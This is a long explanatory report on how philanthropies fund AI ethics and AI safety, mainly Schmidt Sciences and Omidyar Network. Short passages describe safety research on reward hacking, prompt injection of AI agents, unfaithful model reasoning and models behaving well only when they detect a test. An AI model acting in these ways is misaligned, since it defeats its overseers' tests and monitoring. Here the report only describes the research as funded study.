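# Philanthropic funding of both AI ethics and AI safety since 2023

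## The two communities, their separate funders and the quarrel over resources

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates concerned with the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on present social harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor abuses and a lack of accountability for automated decisions. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through either misuse or loss of human control. The two communities developed in different academic traditions and with different donors, and in 2023 they quarreled in public over which harms deserved attention and money. Since then, several grantmakers have begun to pay for both. This may have eased the quarrel, or the same donors may only be funding two separate sets of grants.

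### What each community studies

AI ethics projects typically start with a product already in use and the people it serves badly. For example, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini studied racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), their research led Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020.

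AI safety projects more often start from a way a system could go wrong as it becomes more capable. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues set out a technical agenda for the field in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its designers' measure without doing what they wanted. In a typical project, researchers build a test environment with such a shortcut, measure how often a model takes it, and try a training method that might prevent this.

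The two communities also have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing human extinction. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system does damage, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective represented and which historical inequities the system has absorbed.

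The vocabulary differs accordingly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the language of research papers from the two fields and found words for racial disparity, injustice and legal recourse only in ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks only in safety papers. They also found that the fields share many concerns, including models whose workings nobody can explain, benchmarks that measure the wrong thing and weak governance.

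### Who paid before 2023

Public-interest foundations paid for much of the American work in AI ethics. Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which does research and advocacy on facial recognition and other AI, had received at least $1.9 million by July 2023 from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Mozilla. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project at MIT and Harvard, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its donors were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, Luminate (part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group) and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, so some of the money for AI ethics did come from technology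 fortunes.

AI safety depended on a few people who had made their fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna started Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022 and was probably the field's largest funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spent about $7 million on AI safety that year. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology and has made research grants.

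Funding could differ sharply between organizations. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million in a single grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in California, which was more than DAIR's entire initial funding. The Chronicle's survey of the field named no organization funded by both sets of donors, although a news article is not a full grant record.

### The pause letter and the distraction argument

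OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful for six months. In an excerpt reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), FLI asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

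FLI had cited twelve pieces of research in support, among them "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper who had once overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, so funding was part of the dispute from its first week. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors argued that the harms come from the actions of people and companies, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. They also called it dangerous to let fantasies of an AI-made utopia or apocalypse distract the public.

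Roytburg and Miller count support for the pause as a sign of agreement between the fields, but the reaction of some of the most prominent people in AI ethics is hard to reconcile with that.

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrasted each of FLI's speculative harms with a present one: machine-made propaganda with people's careless reliance on false output, the automation of all jobs with companies' use of artists' work without payment, and loss of control with the security holes in existing chatbots. They wrote that worries about extinction had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks", but they offered no figures. Buolamwini made a similar charge that October, saying that talk of hypothetical harms shifts both resources and legislators' attention.

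The distraction argument holds that money, talent and attention for AI's problems are limited, so talk of extinction diverts some of them to speculative risks and away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller call the outcome "deferred justice", since equity has to wait until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. They also record the opposing complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to implement.

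The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first answered that nobody had to choose. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor among the harms that concerned them, pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act, and wrote that these "are not mutually exclusive challenges". This reply states good intentions but does not address the claim about limited resources.

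Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had earlier worked on AI's social harms and by 2023 was warning of catastrophe, had a better reply. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he compared neglecting future AI risks because of present harms to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change already causes droughts. He also argued that media interest in extinction was speeding up the politics of AI regulation, which would help with present harms too, and that much of the machinery (audits, oversight, tests for harm) would serve both purposes. A year later, people were still asking him to stop his warnings, saying they took up all the attention. He answered in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that both camps wanted government to protect the public, and that their infighting made this less likely.

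Events in 2023 gave some support to both sides. Bengio told TIME that the opposite of crowding out was happening, and cited the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and privacy along with the larger risks. Critics could point to the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics close to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

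*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a more analytical objection, about causation. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, it examines whether the effect occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether it drew anyone away from present harms. Investment in AI did surge, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain the growth in extinction talk. The critics still have one strong point, that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

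The critics' argument that the two communities compete for limited resources looks weaker for grants than they assumed, at least before 2023, because Ford and Open Philanthropy had separate budgets. If Moskovitz and Tuna had not given $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, there is little reason to think that DAIR would have received the money. Safety grants could have reduced ethics funding only indirectly, for example if Ford's staff had read the headlines and moved money out of ethics. The two communities compete directly only when one grantmaker funds both from the same budget, so funding both could worsen the quarrel as easily as settle it.

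### What the experiments tested

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested the part of the argument about public attention. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,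 how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

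One result was in the direction critics predicted. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The larger June study instead estimated a rise of 0.11, well within chance. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than the data justify. Hoes and Gilardi themselves write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for five headlines read in one sitting, though months of news coverage could have a different effect.

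A participant in an introductory course on AI safety ran a far smaller survey, of 82 people. Concern about AI safety correlated positively with concern about AI bias, at r = .28, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .07 to .47. The survey also varied the order of the questions. People asked about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias and no less supportive of funding research on it, and they were somewhat more in favor of policies against bias.

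Some readers on the safety side thought the Zurich result settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a narrower and better reading, in which the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, institutional agendas and the attention of regulators.

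Grant budgets are limited in a way that ratings of concern are not. A survey respondent can rate both discrimination and loss of control nine out of ten, but a program officer with $10 million cannot give $9 million to each. Donors, trustees and foundation staff set grant budgets, and a few of them can change their minds without any change in public opinion. Likewise, if the public lost interest in algorithmic bias, the Ford Foundation would not have to stop funding work on it.

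Grant records are more direct evidence, and the early ones show no collapse in funding. In August 2023, five months after the pause letter, Ford granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It granted DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. The yearly amount rose for both. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so a change in attitudes that spring might not have affected their budgets by August. It is also unknown how much Ford would have given without the extinction debate.

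### Cross-funding and three levels of integration

Cross-funding means one grantmaker, or a group of them, pays for both AI ethics and AI safety work. These arrangements differ greatly in how much they bring people together. An invented foundation, the Alder Fund, can illustrate the differences.

Alder funds both AI ethics and AI safety through separate programs. Its civil-rights program pays lawyers who challenge a biased tenant-screening algorithm, and its science program pays a laboratory that tests whether language models deceive their supervisors. The lawyers and the laboratory may never learn of each other.

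At the **same budget or selection panel** level, Alder puts $5 million into one call for proposals, and a panel with members from both communities has to rank a study of hiring software against a study of sabotage by AI agents. The applicants still work separately, but the panelists must compare the two kinds of harm and defend their ranking to each other.

At the level of the **same project or team**, Alder pays a fairness researcher and a safety researcher to find out together whether a filter against weapons instructions also blocks harmless questions written in a minority dialect. Similar problems have occurred before. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work noting that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased those models against marginalized groups, and they recommend systematically studying how the two fields' safeguards interact.

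A funder that uses only the first of these arrangements holds parallel portfolios, with separate sets of ethics and safety grants and no shared projects, staff or selection process. Combining the fields at one level does not guarantee that they will be combined at the next. A panel drawn from both fields can spend its whole budget on projects that each belong to one field, and a team drawn from both can form with money from two donors who have never spoken.

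### Four ways of dealing with the other side

A shared donor is weak evidence of how people in AI ethics and AI safety treat each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people engage with the other field, based on how directly they address its positions and how far they combine the two sets of concerns.

*Radical confrontation* is an effort to discredit the other side, as in parts of the pause-letter exchange. It can usefully expose whose evidence counts and who gets to decide what deserves funding, but it easily turns into guessing at opponents' motives.

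*Disengagement* means not taking up the other side's positions at all. It is defined as a deliberate refusal, but papers that never raise the subject are also scored this way, which helps explain why 95.4 percent of the papers fall into this mode. A specialist on medical imaging bias who never mentions rogue AI is not necessarily hostile to the other side.

*Compartmentalized coexistence* describes communities that share venues or backers, pursue separate agendas and acknowledge each other mainly in words. FLI's list of present harms in its answer to critics is arguably an example. Coexistence can keep a broad coalition together when it deals with a regulator. It also lets problems between the fields go unstudied, because each side assumes they are the other's job.

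*Critical bridging* means stating disagreements openly while still working on shared problems, for instance by designing a common method of evaluating AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor this mode for research problems but do not claim that it suits every dispute. They leave open how much particular sources of funding encourage confrontation or bridging. Kasirzadeh, who is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which funds both kinds of work.

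If cross-funding reduced hostility, ethics and safety researchers who had never worked together should start applying for grants and publishing together after they receive funding. Advocates from both communities should sign the same letters and help draft them. The two sides would still disagree about extinction risk, but fewer people would accuse the other side of bad faith. These changes should be larger among grantees of the shared funders than among similar groups without such grants.

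If a funder ran parallel portfolios instead, its grant list would include both kinds of organization, but different program officers would have chosen them through different calls, and hardly any grant would name people from both fields. Grantees might meet at the funder's annual conference but keep the same co-authors. Public attacks might continue, or they might stop, more out of tact toward a shared donor than because anyone had changed their mind.

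Hostility could also fall for reasons unrelated to grants, such as a common opponent in the technology lobby. And a foundation may pick people who were already on good terms, so what grantees wrote before the grant, and with whom, matters as much as what they did afterwards.

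## Schmidt Sciences: what its AI programmes pay for

Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and his wife Wendy. It grew out of Schmidt Futures in 2024. It runs a fellowship program for AI researchers, a grant program for technical safety research, and two smaller programs on AI in the workplace and in the humanities. It also contributes to pooled funds for AI safety, including the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. It funds both ethics and safety work, but much less of the former, and many of the projects it supports belong to neither field.

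### The AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 is the oldest of these programs and mixes the two communities most. It began in February 2022 as part of a $125 million, five-year commitment by the Schmidts. Eric Schmidt chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They ask researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and to work on the problems people must have solved along the way. Schmidt Sciences chooses the fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply.

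The seven senior fellows of 2023 could receive up to $7 million between them, and the 19 early-career fellows up to $300,000 each over two years. The 25 fellows of 2024 shared up to $12 million. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced more than $18 million for "researchers working to ensure AI benefits society". This money funded the fourth AI2050 cohort of 28 fellows, whose awards now ran for three years, and brought the total to 99 fellows. The funder named another 28 in October 2026.

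Ten "hard problems" define what the fellows may work on. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* puts bias and fairness under the second problem, together with security, factual accuracy and other faults that could erode public trust. Alignment and catastrophic risk make up the third. The fourth is the use of AI on humanity's great challenges, from disease to space exploration. Jobs and economic inclusion come under the fifth, access to AI under the sixth, and arms races and the governance of frontier AI under the eighth. Fairness researchers, alignment researchers and astronomers can therefore all qualify. Surveillance, labor abuses and legal redress, which are central concerns in AI ethics, are not among Manyika's examples.

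The 2023 early-career cohort worked on a wide range of problems. It included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Amanda Coston, a Berkeley statistician who studies the data problems behind algorithmic decisions, especially those that most affect marginalized groups. Coston's fellowship pays for tools to check whether predictive AI measures what its users think it measures, in settings such as health care and criminal justice. The cohort also included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who later wrote with Gyevnár on the divide between the fields, whose project was on how to align AI systems' goals with human values. Other fellows that year worked on energy storage and greenhouse gas emissions.

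Scientific uses of AI have stayed prominent since then. Seven senior fellows joined in 2025, among them Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who leads a project to build AI tools for scientific discovery. In the announcement, Eric Schmidt called AI "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity.

### The safety grants

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences opened a $10 million program solely for AI safety. Its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), lists 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing power and OpenAI gave access to its models. The grantees included Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan. Two years earlier, Narayanan had written with Sayash Kapoor that worries about extinction were diverting resources from real risks.

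Most of the projects test AI systems or defend them. One concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page so that an AI agent reading it obeys them. Another, on a "cautious Scientist AI", fits Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and so could act as a guardrail on less cautious systems. In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences said it had supported Bengio's safety research but gave no amount, so that support may or may not have been this grant.

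Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a further 20 projects on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model does while answering, often by writing out its reasoning first. People can monitor a model by reading this reasoning, but only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and several of the projects test whether it does. One project looks for Hawthorne effects, changes in behavior that come from knowing someone is watching. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass it and still be dangerous.

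The program is now called Science of Trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it offered much larger awards. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for up to $1 million in one tier and for $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, with most interest in the larger projects. It had three aims:

- to explain and forecast why models that behave well in training go wrong under pressure, in long interactions or in unfamiliar conditions;
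- to develop tests that predict how a model will behave in real use, and methods that change what a model learns and not only what it says;
- to oversee systems whose work people can no longer check for themselves, and to deal with risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

Staff and outside reviewers judge proposals partly on whether they make a plausible argument that the project would reduce risks from frontier AI. According to *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Schmidt Sciences does not fund research that mainly advocates a specific policy or law, which excludes campaigners from both communities. The same document explains that long projects are funded through a series of one-year gifts, and that later years depend on progress toward the proposal's goals. Applications closed on May 17, and decisions were due that summer. The winners do not appear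 in Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* between then and late September.

This program comes closest to AI ethics in its second aim. Schmidt Sciences wants safety tests to have construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Research on discrimination deals with the same problem. If a company trains a hiring algorithm on managers' past ratings, the algorithm may learn whom managers like rather than who does the job well. The research agenda for the call cites a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji, who had earlier audited commercial facial recognition with Joy Buolamwini. Coston's fellowship also deals with validity. Schmidt Sciences is therefore funding work on this problem in both AI safety and AI ethics, though through different programs.

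### Jobs and the humanities

In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) announced over $3 million for 19 studies under AI at Work, its program on the labor market. It chose them from more than 300 applicants and gave each study up to $200,000. A few of the studies deal with who loses from AI. Simon Quach, an economist at the University of Southern California, is using bank and credit card data to study how Uber and Lyft drivers' earnings change when they face competition from driverless taxis. Mitchell Hoffman at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is comparing how AI affects the productivity and pay of disabled and non-disabled food delivery workers, and Johanna Barop at Oxford is studying whether giving workers a say in how firms adopt AI leads to fairer results.

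Most of the others test whether an AI tool is useful. One team is customizing AI tools for employees of East African banks, another is testing a recruitment assistant for small Kenyan businesses, and a third is working with the government of Chile on public procurement. These projects could do a lot of good, but the researchers are studying AI mainly as a possible way to solve other problems.

The humanities program is even further from AI ethics. In December 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) awarded $11 million to as many as 23 teams, who will use AI to find buried archaeological sites, read papyrus scrolls without unrolling them, decipher old shorthand and identify the printers of clandestine books. In October 2026 it announced another $10 million for AI and the humanities. The two sums together are about twice what the first 27 safety projects received.

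### Sorting the projects

Ninety-four of the projects can be sorted by their research questions. A project counts as safety if it is about preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and as ethics if it studies whether AI harms or disadvantages people now, or how those people could hold its users to account. A project that does some of each counts as both. A project that uses AI to study something else, or just makes AI more capable, counts as neither.

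| Group of projects | Safety | Ethics | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 senior fellows, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Safety program, first round and inference-time compute | 45 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| AI at Work, January 2026 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| Humanities, December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 46 | 6 | 3 | 39 | 94 |

Some of these classifications are debatable because the safety projects are sorted by title alone. A few titles, such as "Formal Verification of Software", could describe ordinary computer science, but they count as safety because the funder chose them for a safety program. Two projects count as both safety and ethics, one on privacy in systems of many AI agents and one on deception and misinformation. No title in the safety program mentions bias, fairness, discrimination or labor.

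The five ethics projects at AI at Work are the three on drivers, delivery workers and workers' say, one on wages and employment across demographic groups, and one on whether job training helps workers adjust to AI. A looser rule would also count a study of how an industrial AI assistant affects factory workers' autonomy and job satisfaction.

Schmidt Sciences (2024) describes the projects of its five senior fellows for 2024. Roger Grosse works on safety, specifically on limiting the probability of rare bad behavior that tests might miss. David Autor, a labor economist, studies how AI will affect employment and income, which counts as ethics only if the term is defined broadly. Yejin Choi is developing ways for AI to reflect the values of many different groups, which is both a technical alignment problem and a question about whose values count. The other two are working on scientific discovery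 and on AI agents that cooperate.

The table leaves out the other 94 of the 99 fellows named by 2025, because Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists their names and posts but not their projects, and guessing a project from someone's reputation is unreliable. Abigail Jacobs at Michigan, for example, is known for work on measurement and fairness, but her humanities grant is for analyzing old scientific images. Leaving these fellows out probably makes ethics look scarcer than it is, since Coston would count as ethics and Bryan Wilder, a 2022 fellow who works on equitable decision-making in public health, might too. The totals are therefore a poor guide to Schmidt Sciences' AI grants as a whole.

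Even so, 39 of the 45 projects in the table with no safety component are not AI ethics either. One humanities team is building a searchable database of Black newspapers to find the veiled protest in them. The project is about injustice, but the injustice happened in the 19th century and AI is the research tool. The funder's phrase "AI benefits society" covers this project and a new drug equally well. It does not distinguish between using AI to help people and protecting them from its harms.

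Coston, Hoffman and Quach, whose ethics research Schmidt Sciences funds, are academics who measure effects. Neither Timnit Gebru nor Buolamwini is in Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees*, and the funder's published lists include no award to the organizations they founded. *Awardees* does include several people known for research on bias, but the safety program funds them to do safety research. They include Narayanan; Aylin Caliskan, who showed with him and Joanna Bryson in 2017 that language software absorbs human prejudices from text; and Maarten Sap, who has studied racial bias in the detection of hate speech.

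### Whether the programs bring the two sides together

AI2050 goes furthest toward integrating ethics and safety, because Coston and Hendrycks received their fellowships from the same budget and through the same selection process. Nominations are closed, so outsiders cannot see who was considered or whether anyone had to weigh a fairness project against an alignment project. The selectors may instead have filled places under different hard problems.

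The fellows meet once a year to share their findings and can receive extra money for joint projects, which is the most direct incentive for collaboration in any of the programs. But no joint project between an ethics fellow and a safety fellow appears in the funder's announcements. Kasirzadeh is the best example of someone who works in both communities. She is on the steering committee of FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and is a program co-chair of a conference on safe and ethical AI. But her co-author Gyevnár is not a fellow, so their study of the divide did not result from AI2050 introducing two fellows. Kasirzadeh may also have been chosen because her interests already spanned the two fields.

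In its 2026 safety call, Schmidt Sciences favors proposals that involve several investigators and laboratories, though it says elsewhere that collaboration across institutions is welcome but not required. The laboratories can be in any field, so two groups that both study the inner workings of language models would satisfy the preference as well as a safety group and a fairness group would. Schmidt Sciences also advertised the call on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety read and write, but this would not by itself bring in many ethics researchers.

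Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2025) says that ideal projects will have leaders from both the humanities and AI and will address research questions from both. The funder could make almost the same request for AI ethics and AI safety, but none of its calls described here does.

Outside AI2050, the programs seem to select grantees mostly separately. Five economists and two research organizations reviewed the AI at Work proposals, while the safety and humanities programs each used staff and outside experts. Some people have roles in more than one program. Michael Belinsky, who led the safety program at its launch, also advises AI2050 and speaks for AI at Work, and Autor is both an AI2050 fellow and one of the five economists. But sharing a manager does not in itself put two programs' grantees in contact. The safety program planned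 a meeting in California for its own awardees, where Narayanan could have talked with Bengio, but Coston's fellowship would not have qualified her to attend.

### Eric Schmidt's other interests

Eric Schmidt has invested in AI companies and military drones, and he chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Manyika works for Google, and OpenAI supports a safety program that funds one of OpenAI's board members. An obvious worry is that people with these ties will pay for research that makes AI work better and avoid research that might restrict the industry. The project lists are compatible with this worry, since none of the 47 safety titles is about how AI companies make decisions or about military uses of AI.

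Schmidt Sciences gives a different reason for its choices, arguing that philanthropy should pay academics to do basic safety science because companies have little commercial incentive to do it when the benefits are spread widely and may take years to arrive. This is a good argument for funding the subject, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The funder's case is stronger because its grantees include Narayanan, a prominent critic of the industry's exaggerations, and because AI2050 makes its fellows' work public, so anyone can check the results. However, these facts do not show which proposals the funder would refuse.

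Lists of winners are good evidence of where the money went, but they rarely include rejected applicants. The lack of fairness projects in the safety program would be strong evidence about the reviewers if they had rejected fifty fairness researchers, but weak evidence if hardly any had applied. The effects of funding are even harder to find in a funder's own documents. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* is built around its grantees' success stories, which don't show what the same people would have done without the money. Narayanan's grant might mean that he has warmed to AI safety, or equally that the program paid for the kind of careful testing he had wanted all along.

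## Omidyar Network, Mozilla and the Packard Foundation: stated priorities and actual grants

Omidyar Network, Mozilla and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation are public-interest funders, a group whose AI grants before 2023 went mostly to ethics. In November 2023 they joined seven other foundations in an initiative of more than $200 million on AI in the public interest. Packard has since funded work on extreme risks. Omidyar Network has discussed extreme risks but spent its AI money mainly on ethics, labor and competition. Mozilla has taken part in the safety debate mostly by arguing for open models. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has also funded both ethics and safety, though most of its much larger portfolio has little to do with either.

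### What Omidyar Network said

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, makes grants and invests in companies. In *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (September 2023), it urged leaders to steer generative AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Its examples were bias in automated decisions, disinformation, the elimination of whole occupations and industries, and bioweapons. It thought society had only two or three years before AI models became too sophisticated and widely embedded to audit.

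Omidyar Network proposed much the same remedies for present and extreme harms: liability rules, technical audits, public alternatives to commercial AI, and redress for people harmed by AI. As Bengio has argued, many of these remedies could address both kinds of harm, but the audits would be very different. Someone who can find racial bias in a hiring tool may not know how to measure whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, so a funder worried about bioweapons has to pay for that expertise separately.

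Michele Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar Network, repeated the phrase about current and extreme harms that November in the ten foundations' announcement, *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023). The foundations' shared aims concerned democracy, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability and international rules. The foundations mentioned threats to national and international security, but mostly described work on discrimination, labor rights and corporate power.

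Extreme harms were no longer among the stated priorities a month later, when Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI. The money was meant to bring more kinds of people into the technology's development, promote competition with the dominant companies, and make sure that workers benefit. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* said the purpose was to "prioritize immediate AI risks over existential AI risks". That was the reporter's wording, but it had some basis in focus groups that Omidyar Network had commissioned from the consultancy FGS Global to help it choose projects. The feedback was that racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property should come before existential risk.

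Focus groups are useful for identifying harms people have already experienced, but they are a poor way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Omidyar Network could fairly answer that it aimed to widen the debate beyond experts and executives, and that it would be odd to consult the public and then overrule it.

The group has mostly kept to this emphasis. The strategy that Omidyar Network (2025) described when it made Jawando president lists safety alongside other policy concerns, including competition, privacy, data ownership, inclusion and work. One of the more specific priorities is online safety, which usually means protecting people from abuse on the internet. AP's *New CEO at Omidyar Network, Which Seeks to Loosen Silicon Valley's Grip* (2026) reported that Jawando, as incoming chief executive, planned to consult underrepresented communities, influence state legislatures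 and find models for responsible data centers. One partner, the Model Alliance, had campaigned for a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them.

### What Omidyar Network paid for

The first recipients of the $30 million matched the December announcement. AI Now, a policy research institute, would study the concentration of power in the technology industry. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the American labor movement, would bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators. Humane Intelligence would expand its audits and red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Some of the money would also go to venture capital funds backing companies that use AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and electric-car batteries, work that is neither AI ethics nor AI safety.

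Omidyar Network paid the Collective Intelligence Project to hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", forums for finding out what the wider public wanted from AI. In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended. The assemblies dealt with who chooses those goals, a question people in AI ethics tend to ask. This arguably combines the two fields' concerns, but it does not show that researchers from the two fields worked together. Even a perfectly representative assembly would leave engineers with the problem of making a model do what the assembly had decided.

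Omidyar Network's website lists 31 awards approved between October 2023 and early March 2024, where the list ends. They total about $6.0 million, and some have no obvious connection with AI. The rest of the $30 million may have gone to later grants or companies.

Omidyar Network Fund, the group's foundation, gives a fuller account of the grants in its 2024 tax return, *Form 990-PF*. It paid out $38.1 million that year. Twenty-two payments, totaling $3.4 million, have AI in the recipient's name or the payment's stated purpose. The largest was $405,859 to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $300,000, and AI Now received $150,000. Other grants paid the Associated Press to investigate the effects of generative AI, a European nonprofit to research the technology's negative impacts, and Carnegie Mellon University to run a forum on open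 AI.

A looser count would bring the total to about $4.4 million by adding four more grants: $300,000 to Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology; $275,000 for tools to identify deepfakes; $250,000 to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute; and $223,000 to the Collective Intelligence Project. AI was still a fairly small part of the foundation's work. Its $1.1 million payment for a coalition on worker power in California was more than twice as large as any of its AI grants.

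None of the stated purposes mentions catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of human control. Two recipients come somewhat close to AI safety. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that researches open language models, received $250,000 in general support, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies received $48,200 to analyze what the growth of open-source technology means for national security. Even if both grants count entirely as safety funding, they total less than $300,000, about the same as DAIR alone received.

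The foundation paid the Aspen Institute $120,000 for "Beyond EA", a project of the institute's Philosophy and Society Initiative. EA usually stands for effective altruism, one of the roots of AI safety, so the grant may have funded criticism of that movement. But the tax return does not spell out the abbreviation, and the title could also describe a friendly attempt to improve effective altruism.

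A recipient's name can also mislead readers about a grant's purpose. Omidyar Network approved $150,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology in November 2023. Two months later, the institute announced that it was starting a project, with Omidyar Network's support, on generative AI's effect on social identities, norms and belonging (*IST launches Generative Identity Initiative with support of Omidyar Network*, 2024). The institute's name might instead suggest work on severe misuse.

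In May 2024 the group made another joint commitment on AI ethics. *National Funders Commit $25M* (Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation, 2024) announced support for organizations working to make equity central to AI development in California.

Omidyar Network's clearest spending in the name of safety was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. Together with the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, it bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha reported that the three had invested a combined $7.5 million at the start of 2024, apparently in these shares. Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive of Omidyar Network, praised Anthropic's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety", and the group hoped investors who shared the company's mission would help protect it.

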